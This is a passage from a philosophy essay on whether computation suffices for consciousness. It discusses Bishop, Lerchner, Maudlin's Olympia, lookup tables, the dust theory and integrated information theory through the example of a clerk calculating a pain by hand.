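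Even if the challenge succeeds, it doesn't show that the tea is in pain. To reduce the robot's program to a single line, Bishop first merges its memory and its other states into "super-states", which have no separate parts. When the clerk calculates Anna's pain, the entry for one neuron helps to produce the entries for others during the actual run. In the tea, one state of the whole cup stands for everything on the desk at once, so nothing corresponds to a single entry. A functionalist could therefore stop relying on facts about unused rules and still deny that the tea is in pain, on the grounds that pain requires many parts that act on one another. To answer this, an opponent would have to find regions of the tea that influence each other in the same pattern as Anna's neurons.

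### Lerchner's mapmaker

None of this affects Searle's more general claim, which is about proper computers as well as walls. Bishop quotes him, from a 1992 book, as saying that syntax is not intrinsic to physics. In one common type of circuit, 5 volts stands for "true" and 0 volts for "false". In a standard for connecting devices, "true" is anything from −15 to −3 volts and "false" is anything from 3 to 15. Engineers chose these conventions, and measuring a voltage would not reveal them.

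Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, builds a full argument against computational functionalism on this idea. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind, which put the abstract on its website in March 2026. The argument has five steps:

1. A physical system implements a computation only under a mapping from its physical states to abstract ones.
2. At the scale of brains and machines, physics is continuous. A voltage may settle near a stable value, but physics supplies no finite alphabet of symbols.
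3. To get symbols, something must therefore treat a whole range of different physical states as one and the same. Lerchner calls this alphabetization.
4. Only an agent that already has experiences can do this, because the abstract states are concepts, and concepts come from experience. He calls this agent the mapmaker.
5. So computation presupposes experience and can't be what produces it.

For the third step, Lerchner points out that a change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event but makes no difference to the computation. For the fourth, he says a person acquires the concept of red by meeting many instances of redness and isolating what they share. A computer program could group the same instances, but he thinks it would only have located a dense region in some data.

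He also imagines a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. Depending on the key used to interpret it, the series represents a melody, the same melody backwards, or stock prices. Since the device is the same in each case, he concludes that no computation belongs to the device itself.

Lerchner thinks an artificial system could have experiences, but only because of its physical make-up, whereas some critics of functionalism say that only living things can have them. He therefore rejects the replacement argument. A chip that copies a neuron's firing leaves out the neuron's metabolism and its place in the body's chemistry, so he thinks the replacement removes the basis of the patient's experience. But his view implies that a rational patient would sincerely complain of a headache he doesn't have.

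Published replies to Lerchner's argument vary widely. *The Structural Conditions of the Mapmaker* (2026) accepts the argument in full and adds three conditions that it describes as underspecified in Lerchner's account of the mapmaker. Alex Bogdan objects that the argument assumes that having a genuine concept requires experience, which risks settling the matter by definition.

Bogdan's objection is a good one, but there is an earlier problem, which concerns what it takes to sort physical states into groups. A circuit that responds in the same way to 2.0 and 2.1 volts groups them together whether or not anyone is watching, just as rivers branched before there were people with the concepts to describe them as branching. Lerchner accepts that circuits have stable states and denies only that this makes them symbols. A functionalist can agree, because Block's formula for pain mentions pin pricks,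 noises and causal relations, and it can be true of a creature without anyone interpreting a symbol.

Lerchner doesn't want to place a little reader inside the head, so he says that the mapmaker is the whole organism, whose metabolism filters a continuous environment into discrete states without choosing where to divide it. He therefore accepts that a physical process can do the sorting by itself, and he needs to explain why a metabolism can do it and a circuit can't. He can't answer that the organism has experiences and the circuit doesn't, because whether a machine could have experiences is the question in dispute.

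Like the earlier stone example, his melody example shows that one series of states can fit many computations. Most of the keys that match the states to those computations would fail if the device also had to respond correctly to other inputs.

Lerchner also argues that a logic gate switches only because a voltage crosses a threshold, never because something hurts. The same is true of a neuron. He would answer that Anna's pain is physical and so can affect what happens in her brain. But a functionalist says the same about pain in a machine, which on this view consists of the physical causes and effects among the machine's parts.

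### States that belong to the system

Kanai and Ma agree with Searle that a computation can't make anything conscious if it exists only in an observer's mapping of physical states to computational ones. They infer that a computational theory of consciousness should count only states that are the system's own. A system that implements a computation realises it intrinsically only if each group of physical states that the mapping treats as one state also corresponds to a real distinction within the system, one that affects how the system behaves when disturbed.

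Their full definition requires that physical causes inside the system carry it from one state to the next, and that interventions change its states in a lawful way. Renaming the states must leave the structure unchanged, and the present state, together with the input and any intervention, must determine the next state. The stone doesn't meet these requirements. If we warm it in the third minute, it doesn't go into another state of the toy machine, and nothing about the stone groups s₁, s₂ and s₆ together. The definition draws the line between natural and arbitrary states that Chalmers had doubted anyone could draw, without relying on how natural the states seem to us.

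The conditions don't always pick out a single computation, though. One example is a gate with three voltage levels, whose output is high when both inputs are high, low when both are low, and middling otherwise. If only high counts as 1, the gate computes "and", because its output is 1 only when both inputs are. If middling counts as 1 too, the gate computes "or", because its output is 1 when at least one input is. Percy cites such gates as evidence that what a device computes is up to us. Both groupings seem to meet Kanai and Ma's conditions, since either one lets us predict the next state correctly however we set the inputs.

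A functionalist can accept that the gate really does both. The pattern of dependence among its three levels exists however we group them, and the two groupings are less detailed descriptions of it. Even if a brain or a desk realises several computations at once, one of them might still be a pain. But a functionalist must still say which level of detail matters. Kanai and Ma treat that as a further question, which their definition doesn't answer.

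### Is the clerk a reader or a part?

A hand calculation seems to suit Lerchner's account better than a computer does, because the clerk doing it is a mapmaker. He has experiences, and he treats a neat P and an untidy P as the same letter. Lerchner would still deny that the calculation contained a second experience, because on his account the clerk's experience came first and the marks are only tokens.

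We can replace the clerk with a scanner and a mechanical arm. The scanner groups neat and untidy letters together as he does, the arm writes the next row, and the same marks follow. So sorting the shapes is a causal process that doesn't require any experience of the letters or beliefs about their meaning.

Suppose two clerks have copies of the same sheet but different rulebooks. One continues the calculation of Anna's burn, and the other works out a table of tides. The marks alone don't compute either one. Each clerk forms a system with his sheet and rulebook, and the two systems would respond differently if we changed the same letter on both sheets. We don't need an outside observer to choose the right key, because each clerk is already using one.

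This works only if the clerk counts as part of the system. Kanai and Ma require the causes to lie within the system's boundary, and nothing on the sheet alone makes P lead to W. Percy seems to exclude the person. He says that if we drew a Turing machine in sand and worked it ourselves, it would depend on an outside observer for its meaning and wouldn't be a truly causal mechanism. But he also describes a laptop that displays a maths problem and a robot that reads it from the screen and speaks the answer to a blind user, and he treats the two as one system carrying out one algorithm. The clerk does much the same job as the robot, so it is hard to see why he should be only an observer.

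In a comparison that has consequences for paper, Kanai and Ma describe two ways of building a small machine with two variables. In one version, a single component holds the second variable, and the machine overwrites its value at every step. In the other, a chain of components holds the values, with a separate component for each step, and the machine overwrites none of them. The two versions give identical outputs until the chain runs out. But holding the variable fixed requires clamping one component in the first version and a whole series in the second. Kanai and Ma conclude that the two versions have different internal structures, and they leave open whether the difference matters for consciousness.

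A clerk who erases old values and writes in new ones resembles the machine with one lasting component, while a clerk who starts a fresh sheet at every step resembles the chain. Turing's paper machine included an eraser, whereas Schweizer drew his tape afresh each time. If experience depends on lasting components that feed back into themselves, only the clerk with the eraser might produce a pain. It would be very odd for a pain to depend on whether the clerk erases or takes a new sheet. A functionalist could reply that the second clerk always works from the newest sheet, so "the latest entry for this neuron" is a lasting part of the system even though the paper changes.

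### Percy's trilemma

Percy thinks no computational theory has explained where to draw the boundary. He argues that before we can say which algorithm a physical thing is running, we have to separate it from its surroundings, decide which of its features are inputs and outputs, and assign meanings to their values. He considers all of these choices arbitrary unless an observer makes them.

The meanings cause the least trouble, and Percy accepts that theories about causal structure can do without them. Choosing the inputs and outputs is harder. He describes a mechanism with two inputs and two outputs. The first output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and the second is 1 when both inputs are. Someone who looks only at the second output sees an "and" gate, while someone who looks at both outputs sees a device that adds two binary digits. If all such algorithms run at once, we can still hope that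 the ones needed for a mind are so complex that few objects contain them.

The boundary is harder to settle, because everything is causally connected to its surroundings. Percy thinks people are attracted to computational theories by the claims that the computation makes a causal difference, that any suitable material can carry it out, and that only a modest share of things in the world are conscious. His trilemma is that every theory he examines has to weaken at least one of these claims.

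One way to fix the boundary is to require every step to use the same physical medium. This would rule out a pain on paper, since the clerk's calculation passes through graphite, light, nerves and muscles. But it could also rule out a laptop, which may use magnetism and pulses of light as well as electric currents, and Percy finds no natural reason for this rule. Another way is to look for a sharp physical boundary, which quantum entanglement might provide. But a program can model entanglement without producing any, so a theory that required real entanglement would conflict with the idea that a mind could exist in any material able to carry out the right computation.

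If we accept every boundary instead, there seem to be many more minds. Percy imagines a person beside a river. The river may not be conscious, but the person and the river together form a system that contains everything needed for the person's consciousness. If there is a pain at the clerk's desk, there would also be one in the desk plus the lamp, in the whole building, and in the building plus the street.

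This difficulty doesn't seem to be specific to computation. If Anna's pain is a biological process in her brain, that process also takes place within the larger object made up of Anna and her chair, but nobody infers that there are two sufferers. A functionalist can likewise say that there is one pain at the desk and many ways of drawing a boundary around it. Percy considers restricting consciousness to exactly the part that carries out the algorithm, but he worries that the right part can't be too exact, because people grow, change and probably have spare capacity in their brains without ceasing to be conscious. That is a reason to accept some vagueness about where a conscious system ends, as Mogensen does about what counts as a brain. Percy recommends that computationalists accept the extra minds, and suggests that our resistance to them comes from a capacity that evolved for dealing with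 animals and other people. A functionalist who counts only one pain at the desk doesn't need to accept them.

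## Would a recording or a lookup table do as well as a live calculation?

Given the inputs n d d n n, the toy machine leaves the trace C C P P W C. One clerk can write this trace by following the six rules, and another can write an identical one by copying the first clerk's sheet. If calculating Anna's burn by hand could bring about a pain, we need to know whether copying out the result would bring about a second one.

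The letters get onto the two sheets in different ways. Suppose somebody changes the fourth letter on both sheets from P to C before the clerks write the fifth. The clerk who is calculating sees a C and the input n, so he writes C. The copyist is looking at the original, so he still writes W. He would also have written W if the fourth input had been d, although the rules would then have required P.

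Unlike in the calculation, no letter on the copyist's sheet helps to cause the next one, and the copyist's procedure wouldn't give the right letters for other inputs. Functionalists usually appeal to the second difference, the lack of counterfactual structure, and Chalmers excludes stones in the same way. An ordinary calculation has both the causal links and the counterfactual structure, but a system can have either without the other.

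*The conscious tape*, a post on the forum Less Wrong, argues that if a computer can compute consciousness, then a static record of the result should be conscious too. One commenter finds this hard to accept if the tape holds only the final answer, but is comfortable with it if the tape holds the entire history of the computation. Another replies that a history of consciousness isn't consciousness, just as a full log of a program's run isn't the program. But the second commenter would accept that a machine replaying the tape reproduces the original consciousness. This seems too generous, because replaying the tape adds movement to the record without making the states depend on one another.

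### Maudlin's lazy machine

The best-known argument about recordings comes from Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*. Tim Maudlin gives no weight to the intuition that water pipes or beer cans can't feel. He finds it incomprehensible that pulses of water could give rise to a toothache, but no less so that impulses in neurons could. He isn't moved by slowness either, even in a machine that spends 999 years out of every thousand in pieces. He aims to show that three claims can't all be true:

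1. Sufficiency: for any experience, such as a toothache, there is a program and a starting tape such that any machine that runs the program on that tape has the experience while it does so.
2. Necessity: nothing has a toothache unless one can correctly describe it as carrying out some non-trivial computation.
3. Supervenience: what a system experiences during a period depends only on its physical activity during that period. An inert object that doesn't interact with the system therefore can't start or stop a toothache.

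Maudlin then asks how little a machine could do and still run the toothache program. He starts with Klara, an ordinary clockwork machine perhaps as large as the solar system. Instead of a paper tape, it uses a row of water troughs, where a full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. He lines up the troughs in the order Klara visits them during the toothache run. If Klara visits a trough twice, he adds another at the later place and joins the two with a pipe.

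Next he describes a simpler machine, Olympia. Its main part is an arm that travels along the row from left to right. A hose on the arm fills the troughs Klara would have filled, and the arm knocks open the drains of those Klara would have emptied. Olympia makes the same changes as Klara in the same order, and the arm passes through one position for each of Klara's steps. But it would do the same whatever the troughs contained. Maudlin says that the arm processes no information, so by the necessity claim it can't have a toothache.

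Finally, Maudlin gives Olympia the missing counterfactual structure. Each trough gets a float, and a latch holds the float at the height where the water should be when the arm arrives. The arm releases the latch as it passes. If the water is at the expected level, the float stays where it is. If not, the float moves and pulls a chain, which removes a block of wood from the gears of a complete copy of Klara, already set to the right state for that step. The copy takes over and the arm stops. With a copy for every step, Olympia would follow the program whatever was on the tape.

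When Olympia runs on the original tape, no float moves, the chains hang slack, and the gears in every copy of Klara stay still. Olympia is running the toothache program, so by the sufficiency claim there is a toothache. If somebody takes the copies away, only an arm with a hose is left, so by the necessity claim there is no toothache. But exactly the same things happen in both cases, so by the supervenience claim there must be a toothache in both or in neither.

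The construction also works on paper. Suppose the copyist writes out C C P P W C while five colleagues sleep at desks behind him. Each has the rulebook and a sheet with the right letter for one step. If an input differs from the expected n d d n n, a bell wakes the colleague for that step, who takes over and follows the rules. The office would then respond correctly to any inputs, but only while the sleepers are there. With Anna's program in place of the toy machine, someone who thinks that the full counterfactual structure is what matters has to say that there is a pain in the office only because of people who sleep throughout.

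### Can idle machinery make a difference?

A defender of the computational view might say that the physical activity isn't really the same with and without the copies of Klara, since different counterfactuals are true of it. Maudlin responds by comparing the case to a pinball table. Removing pins that the ball never touches doesn't change the ball's path or how a physicist would explain it. It changes only what would have happened if someone had launched the ball differently.

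He also describes two smaller changes to Olympia. In one, somebody hangs a thin piece of metal between the motionless gear teeth of each copy of Klara. The gears would now jam if a float pulled out the wooden block, so Olympia has lost its counterfactual structure. On the computational view it has therefore lost its toothache too, although the metal touches no part of it. In the other, the chains slowly rust until they would snap if a float pulled on them. No float ever does, but the toothache is supposed to end at that point.

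Similarly, suppose a clerk is calculating in the normal way, and a supervisor stands behind him with orders to correct any letter that departs from C C P P W C. Every letter matches, so the supervisor changes nothing. But the office can no longer give the right response to other inputs, because the supervisor would replace it with the recorded one. It is hard to believe that he could end a pain just by standing there.

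Maudlin thinks the computational view would also complicate ordinary brain research. Suppose a perfect instrument records every firing in a person's brain during two periods, and the records match exactly. Researchers would conclude that the person's experience was the same both times. On the computational view, they would also have to consider whether a connection that carried no signal in either period had broken in between. This example is less damaging than it sounds, because someone who thinks experience depends on a vast number of dispositions can say that losing one makes almost no difference. The example of the pieces of metal is harder to dismiss because the metal disables every copy of Klara at once.

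Maudlin concludes that running a program isn't enough for experience, but he doesn't reject functionalism. One can ignore the chemistry of neurons and keep the electrical pulses, or ignore the electricity and keep the pattern of causes and effects, and he has no objection to a conscious brain made of silicon or water pipes. The computational view ignores the causes and effects too. A slack chain in Olympia transmits information about the water because it would have pulled out the block if the water had been different. A chain too rusted to pull out the block transmits none, although neither chain moves.

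The objection to Olympia doesn't apply to an ordinary hand calculation, because the earlier marks help produce the later ones. If Maudlin is right, the clerk could still be bringing about a pain on paper, but carrying out Anna's program wouldn't guarantee it.

### Bishop deletes the unused steps

Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002) removes unused possibilities from a program, whereas Maudlin adds idle machinery. Bishop imagines a robot, R1, whose program has the same fine-grained organisation as a system known to have experiences. R1 looks at a red square and keeps reporting its colour. Because the input never changes, we know which way the program will go at each branch. Bishop replaces the branches one at a time with fixed instructions to go that way. The final robot, R2, goes through the same states as R1, but would do so whatever was in front of it.

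Bishop borrows the form of Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons with chips. If R1 sees bright red and R2 sees nothing, the red must fade or disappear somewhere between them. But two neighbouring robots differ only in states that neither was going to enter. Bishop finds it implausible that removing those states could affect what a robot sees, so he concludes that if R1 has an experience, R2 has the same one. By the mapping he used for the cup of tea, any ordinary object would then have it too.

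One might reply that R2 has lost something important, its sensitivity to input. Bishop answers by imagining a fault in R1. The robot stores the image from its camera in a memory called a frame store, and damage to the link between them leaves the frame store permanently showing a red square. R1 now reports red whatever is in front of it. But its program is unchanged and reads the same numbers as before, so Bishop thinks its experience must be unchanged too, much like a person's hallucination of red.

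Chalmers, in a short response on his website, says that Bishop has removed the wrong kind of sensitivity. A blind person can't respond to light, but her thoughts would still have gone differently if earlier ones had been different. The robot with the damaged link resembles her, while R2 resembles a humanoid programmed in advance to pass through one particular series of brain states. Chalmers thinks it most plausible that the blind person is conscious and the humanoid is not.

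He also thinks the deletions gradually destroy the robot's beliefs. If its beliefs fade along with its experience, the robot's case is not like Joe's, because the robot has no beliefs left that could be wrong about what it feels.

Ron Chrisley, in a talk meant to rebut Bishop, *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness*, took him to conclude that a computational theory of consciousness can't be physicalist if it relies on counterfactuals. If counterfactual properties aren't physical, two states that differ only in them would be physically the same but feel different. But two robots that would act differently in some situation are normally built differently too. The deleted instructions were stored somewhere in R1, and one could find the place with a microscope. Maudlin's version avoids this difficulty because it compares what happens in the machines, not how they are built.

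The argument from deletions also has a gap, because the calculation still depends on its input after the unused rules are removed. Suppose a clerk gets a separate rulebook for each step of the toy calculation, and we tear out every line except the one he will need. At the fourth step, the remaining line tells him to write W and output "guard" if he sees P and n. He still reads the P and the n, and he still writes W because of them. If the input had been d, he would have found no line for it and stopped.

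Bishop's replacement goes further than tearing out unused lines. It gives the clerk the unconditional instruction "write W". The clerk no longer has to look at the P or the n, so they no longer cause him to write the W. This changes what actually happens at the desk, not just what might have happened. A functionalist can therefore agree with Bishop that tearing out unused lines makes no difference to a pain, but deny that the clerk produces a pain when he only follows unconditional instructions to write letters.

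### Which premise should a functionalist give up?

The cases on paper now differ in two respects, although all of them produce the same letters.

| Case | Would it respond correctly to other inputs? | Do the letters help to cause later letters? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calculation | Yes | Yes |
| Calculation with unused lines torn out | No | Yes |
| Copyist with sleeping colleagues | Yes | No |
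| Copyist alone | No | No |

Someone who thinks that only the middle column matters will look for a pain in the office with the sleepers and not in the one with the torn rulebooks. Chalmers defends roughly this position and so, in Maudlin's terms, rejects the supervenience claim. He admits that it may be hard to see how mere sensitivity to what might have happened could affect consciousness, but he says the same is true of any physical property. If the link between physical properties and experience is a law of nature that we couldn't have worked out in advance, some of the properties in that law might be dispositions.

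This position is coherent, but it weakens Chalmers's own argument for organisational invariance, which depends on our finding it incredible that experience could change while everything in the person's head carried on as before. The pieces of metal between the gear teeth change even less than his chips do. Maudlin makes this point about such arguments generally, and warns that anyone who ignores our intuitions about Olympia has less right to appeal to our intuitions about a surgeon installing chips.

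Eric Barnes argues in *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991) that Olympia doesn't compute at all, because in a real computation the input must be an active cause of what the machine does. The water in Olympia's troughs holds up each float that should be up, but this only lets the arm carry on as it would have anyway. On this view, Olympia isn't running the toothache program, so it is no counterexample to the sufficiency claim, and all three of Maudlin's claims could be true. The copyist with the sleeping colleagues fails Barnes's test for the same reason as Olympia.

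Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, rejects a different assumption, that a machine must have the structure for every possible input before it can run a program on any of them. He ties implementation to the dispositions of the material that does the computing. Computing then consists entirely of changes in that material, and a system can implement a program running on some inputs but not others. A clerk with torn rulebooks could be such a system, since he is disposed to write W on seeing P and n, and does so. The copyist presumably isn't, because he is disposed to write whatever letter he sees on the original. Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, similarly objects that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm for computing a function and the actual computations.

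Barnes and Klein offer functionalists a better reply than Chalmers does. Functionalists can say that a pain requires states that really produce one another, and that machinery for dealing with other inputs matters only if it takes part. This fits the definition of a functional role as a causal role and is close to what Maudlin himself recommends. It also implies, as one would hope, that the supervisor and the sleepers make no difference, because they do nothing.

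It does require a stricter account of implementation than the one Chalmers gave. The office with the sleepers arguably satisfies all six conditions for the toy machine, since its states follow one another correctly for every input. Functionalists would have to add that the same parts that pass through the states must also make each state depend on the one before. They could also no longer exclude Bishop's cup of tea because it would not have responded to other inputs. They would have to exclude it because it has no parts that interact as Anna's neurons do.

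### A table with every answer in it

A recording has the right inner states for only one series of inputs, while a lookup table can give the right outputs for every series without having those inner states.

For the toy machine, we can list every series of up to five signals, starting from C, and write the correct final output next to each. There are two possible signals, so the table has 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 entries. The entry for n d d is "withdraw", the entry for n d d n is "guard", and the entry for n d d n n is blank. A clerk with this table keeps a list of the signals so far, finds the matching entry and gives the output. For the first five signals, nobody outside the room could tell him from a clerk with the six rules.

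Inside the room, only the clerk with the rules has a letter for the current state. If somebody changes it from P to C just before an n arrives, he gives no output instead of "guard". In the other clerk's table, changing the entry for n d d n would affect only the output for that exact series, because no entry helps to produce any other. One could still count every list ending in d as P, as with Chalmers's device that records its inputs, but nothing in a table of Anna's responses would correspond to her individual neurons.

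Ned Block used a table of this kind in his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* to argue that good conversation isn't enough for intelligence. The programmers of his imaginary machine have written out every sensible typed conversation that could fit into an hour. When somebody types a remark, the machine finds a conversation that begins the same way and types the next line. It could pass for a person for the hour. Block thought it had about as much intelligence as a toaster, because all the intelligence in its answers came from the programmers.

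Such a machine could never be built, because the tables grow far too quickly. With just two possible signals and one signal a second, a table that covers an hour needs about 10¹⁰⁸⁴ entries. But Block needed the machine to be possible only in principle, as with his nation of a billion people. Putnam's perfect actors had pain without the usual dispositions to behave, whereas a table of everything Anna might do after burning her hand would have those dispositions, and a functionalist has no reason to think it would be in pain. Maudlin says that functionalism requires a system to produce the right output by the right sort of causal process.

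If the programmers filled in each entry of the table by calculating what Anna's brain would do, a functionalist who accepts that hand calculations can involve pain should expect those calculations to have involved an enormous amount of it. Looking up an entry afterwards wouldn't add any more, just as copying out a trace wouldn't.

Lookup tables also pose a problem for the replacement argument. A chip replacing a single neuron could contain a small table of that neuron's responses, and the pattern among the neurons would survive. Suppose larger tables then replace groups of neurons, whole regions, and finally the entire brain. The patient's behaviour never changes, but the organisation inside his head gradually disappears. Halfway through, he still complains of a headache. A functionalist who says the headache has faded is describing a patient much like Joe, whom Chalmers found too implausible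 to accept.

The functionalist can say that the patient's beliefs are fading too, as Chalmers says about Bishop's robots. Opponents of the original argument will then want to say the same about Joe, whose neurons have been replaced by chips. Their claim is weaker, because it is more plausible that beliefs depend on how a system is organised than on neurons. But the functionalist can no longer rely on the patient's words, and needs the further claim that beliefs depend on inner organisation and not just on behaviour, which an opponent may not grant.

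### Pain without any run

Some people accept that a recording has experiences and take the idea further. If replaying stored states is as good as calculating them, the states might not need to cause one another, and then it is hard to see why they need to be in the same place or occur in the right order. Arnold Zuboff's "The Story of a Brain" removes the causal connections and the shared location but keeps the timing. As Maudlin describes it, scientists stretch the connections between a brain's neurons, then cut them and attach a cartridge to each neuron that makes it fire when it would have fired anyway. Finally they scatter the neurons across the universe.

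Zuboff meant this as a problem for the idea that the state of a person's nervous system controls his experience. Maudlin thinks it is a problem only for a very weak notion of a pattern of activity. Once the connections are gone, whether one neuron fires no longer depends on whether another does, so the scattered neurons don't run the brain's program or have functional roles. Each neuron is like a letter on the copyist's sheet, because something else determines when it fires.

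In Greg Egan's 1994 novel *Permutation City*, Paul Durham runs a simulation of himself and has its states computed in scrambled order on scattered machines. The simulated Durham counts aloud and notices nothing unusual. Durham concludes that a mind can assemble itself from events spread anywhere in space and time, like a pattern in dust, and that no computer has to put them in order. On this "dust theory", the letters C, C, P, P, W and C could be in six books from six centuries and still make up a run of the toy machine.

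The simulated man's failure to notice is weak evidence. He says the same words because his states are the same, and he would say them whether or not anyone felt anything. Also, a clerk normally has to work out the earlier rows of Anna's program before writing down the thousandth. If somebody has already worked out the rows in order, a functionalist can attribute the experience to that work and deny that scattering the results creates another.

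The dust theory also abandons the distinctions that made functionalism informative. A dust theorist accepts that Bishop's cup of tea shares the robot's feelings, and so can't explain why Anna is in pain and her chair isn't. Egan himself has raised another objection. If every pattern we could find in the dust were somebody's experience, experiences that broke up into chaos at the next moment would far outnumber experiences of a world with stable laws. We should then expect our own experience to be much less orderly than it is.

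Bruno Marchal (2009), in a mailing-list post, takes Olympia to show that computationalism is incompatible with the claim that consciousness depends on physical activity. *Olympia's Beautiful and Profound Mind*, another mailing-list post, credits him with discovering a similar argument independently in 1988. Marchal keeps computationalism and concludes that consciousness isn't tied to any physical activity. He thinks this conclusion, together with another of his arguments, shows that physics must follow from a theory of consciousness based on a purely mathematical theory of computation. On his view, the computation that corresponds to Anna's pain would exist as prime numbers do, whether or not anybody ever carried it out.

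Marchal's three-way choice is the same as Maudlin's, but he gives up much more to keep the sufficiency claim, that the right program is always enough for a pain. Maudlin tied experience to current physical activity because stimulating a part of the brain can cause a pain immediately. Without that tie, somebody has to derive this regularity, and the rest of physics, from mathematics. Until they do, rejecting the sufficiency claim seems the more modest response.

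The view also makes it hard to see why anything we do about pain matters. A commenter on *The conscious tape* asks whether we would have to switch on a dormant machine whose program contained a mind. One could describe any later state of the machine by its initial state and a number, so perhaps starting a counter would be enough. Or one might destroy the machine, since that wouldn't affect its mathematical counterpart. Another commenter suggests applying the same reasoning to a comatose patient, by starting a stopwatch and announcing that the patient is well. Likewise, if Anna's pain exists as a piece of mathematics whatever happens in the kitchen, keeping her hand off the stove doesn't prevent it. To show why keeping it off still matters, Marchal would have to explain why the pains that people physically undergo count for more than the rest.

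## Could paper lack a physical property that experience needs?

Marchal separates experience from physical activity altogether. Most scientists who reject computational functionalism instead tie experience to a particular physical property. Searle spoke of the brain's causal powers without identifying them, but there are now several candidates. If one of them is right, a clerk could follow Anna's program perfectly and cause no pain, because his office would lack the property.

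### Integrated information

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed integrated information theory, or IIT, in 2004. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, IIT identifies consciousness with a kind of information that requires physical and not merely functional integration. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, start from features they take every experience to have, such as being unified and being one specific experience among many. They argue that a physical system can have these features only if its parts constrain one another, so that the whole has effects on itself that the parts wouldn't have separately. The amount of this integration is called Φ (phi).

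Suppose, for example, that two cards each show 0 or 1, and at every tick each takes the other's old value. If the first card shows 1, the second will show 1 next. If we cut the link from the first card to the second and toss a coin instead, the second card's next value becomes random. Cutting the other link does the same to the first card. Any cut makes a difference, so the pair has a Φ above zero. If each card kept its own value instead, there would be no links between them and the pair's Φ would be zero.

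The pair would also score zero if the first card affected the second but the second didn't affect the first. The score depends on the cut that makes the least difference, and cutting the connection from the second card to the first would change nothing, because there isn't one. For the same reason, the theory implies that a network in which signals only travel forwards isn't conscious, however complicated it is.

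A full calculation has to try every way of dividing a system. Three parts can be split into two groups in three ways, but a hundred parts can be split in about 6 × 10²⁹ ways. *Beyond mimicry* notes that this limits the calculation to fairly small networks. Mayner (2023) explains in *Integrated Information Theory* that the measure depends on causes rather than correlations, so the calculation also requires knowing what each part would do if somebody changed the others.

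The best evidence for the theory comes from human brains. The cerebellum has 69 billion of our 86 billion nerve cells, yet Tononi and Koch report that people who lose most of it don't complain of any loss of consciousness. Mayner attributes this to its wiring, which consists of many separate modules with largely one-way connections. Researchers can also roughly test for integration in patients by sending a magnetic pulse into the brain, recording the electrical response on the scalp, and measuring how far a computer can compress the recording. A widespread and varied response compresses poorly. The resulting index has reliably distinguished people who are awake or dreaming from people in dreamless sleep, and has also tracked consciousness under anaesthesia and after brain injury.

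A functionalist would also expect much of this, because if the parts of Anna's brain stop affecting one another, her brain stops running the program that functionalists identify with her pain. To tell the theories apart, we need a system that runs the same program but lacks the wiring that experience might need.

### A computer that matches in function

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, apply IIT to pairs of systems made of simple on-off units. In each pair, one system is a basic stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in memory as ordinary computers do. It simulates the other system with full functional equivalence. According to IIT, the two can match in function without matching in experience, whatever function the simulated system has. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a digital computer could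 reproduce our behaviour, possibly even by simulating our neurons, without reproducing what we feel.

According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), the reason is that a computer probably doesn't form a single causal whole. It divides into many parts with little causal structure of their own, whatever software it runs. It would divide in the same way whether it was calculating tides or Anna's burn.

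*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* describes another example, in which three small networks could each work a tollbooth by counting eight coins. The networks give the same outputs and their total states follow one another in the same way, but their units affect one another differently, so IIT assigns them different structures. Chalmers could accept a difference here, because he considers how a system's components depend on one another as well as its total states.

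Chalmers and Tononi disagree about the simulated brain. A computer that simulates Anna neuron by neuron has an entry in memory for each neuron, and changing an entry affects later entries in the right pattern. Chalmers counts this as the same organisation as Anna's brain, although every effect passes through a shared processor. In IIT, experience depends on how the physical units themselves constrain one another, and the computer's units aren't connected as Anna's neurons are. Findlay and colleagues show what follows from IIT, but that can't show that Chalmers is wrong about which kind of organisation matters.

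### What IIT implies for the clerk

The theory's consequences for a clerk have to be inferred from its treatment of computers and from Tononi and Koch's claim that groups of people and heaps of sand aren't conscious. One mark affects another only through the clerk, whose brain is far more integrated than the office as a whole. Tononi holds that only the more integrated of two overlapping systems can be conscious, so the clerk would have an experience and the office wouldn't.

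If a scanner and a mechanical arm replaced the clerk, the office would no longer contain a highly integrated brain. But it would then be a very slow stored-program computer, which under IIT should count as many small systems rather than one, like any other such computer. Putnam's ban on minds within minds led to different conclusions about the clerk and the arm, an oddity that IIT avoids.

IIT doesn't rule out paper as a material, though. *What we are is more than what we do* allows that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious. *The Problem with Phi* reports a similar claim by Tononi and Koch about electronic devices with the connections and dynamics of a brain. Suppose 10¹¹ paper flaps were joined by threads so that each rose or fell depending on the flaps connected to it, much as Anna's neurons fire depending on one another. If the flaps really had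 the causal structure of her brain, IIT would seem to imply that they were in pain. Mayner describes the calculation as using the system's states and the interactions of its elements, and doesn't mention seconds, so it might not matter if a flap took a year to move.

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out that even inactive elements count in IIT. A neuron that is silent but could fire contributes to an experience in a way that a disabled neuron doesn't. IIT's defenders therefore also have to accept that a piece of metal between motionless gears could change an experience without touching anything that moves, which many people found hard to believe about Maudlin's machine.

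The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects instead that Φ can be high in systems that nobody would expect to be conscious. In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist*, he isn't much bothered that a thermostat gets a tiny score, but he thinks the theory fails unless large scores go to systems that seem conscious. In reply, Tononi accepted that a flat square grid of XOR gates, which each output 1 when exactly one of their two inputs is 1, would be conscious. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Aaronson estimates that a grid with *n* gates has a Φ of about √*n*, so a grid with a million gates on each side would score about a million. The same gates in a single line would score almost nothing.

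Functionalists who believe in headaches on paper can't object that the grid sounds absurd. But we should trust a theory of consciousness only if it gives the right answers in cases where we are already confident. If our confidence about the grid is worthless, we have fewer cases for testing theories.

### Does experience need life?

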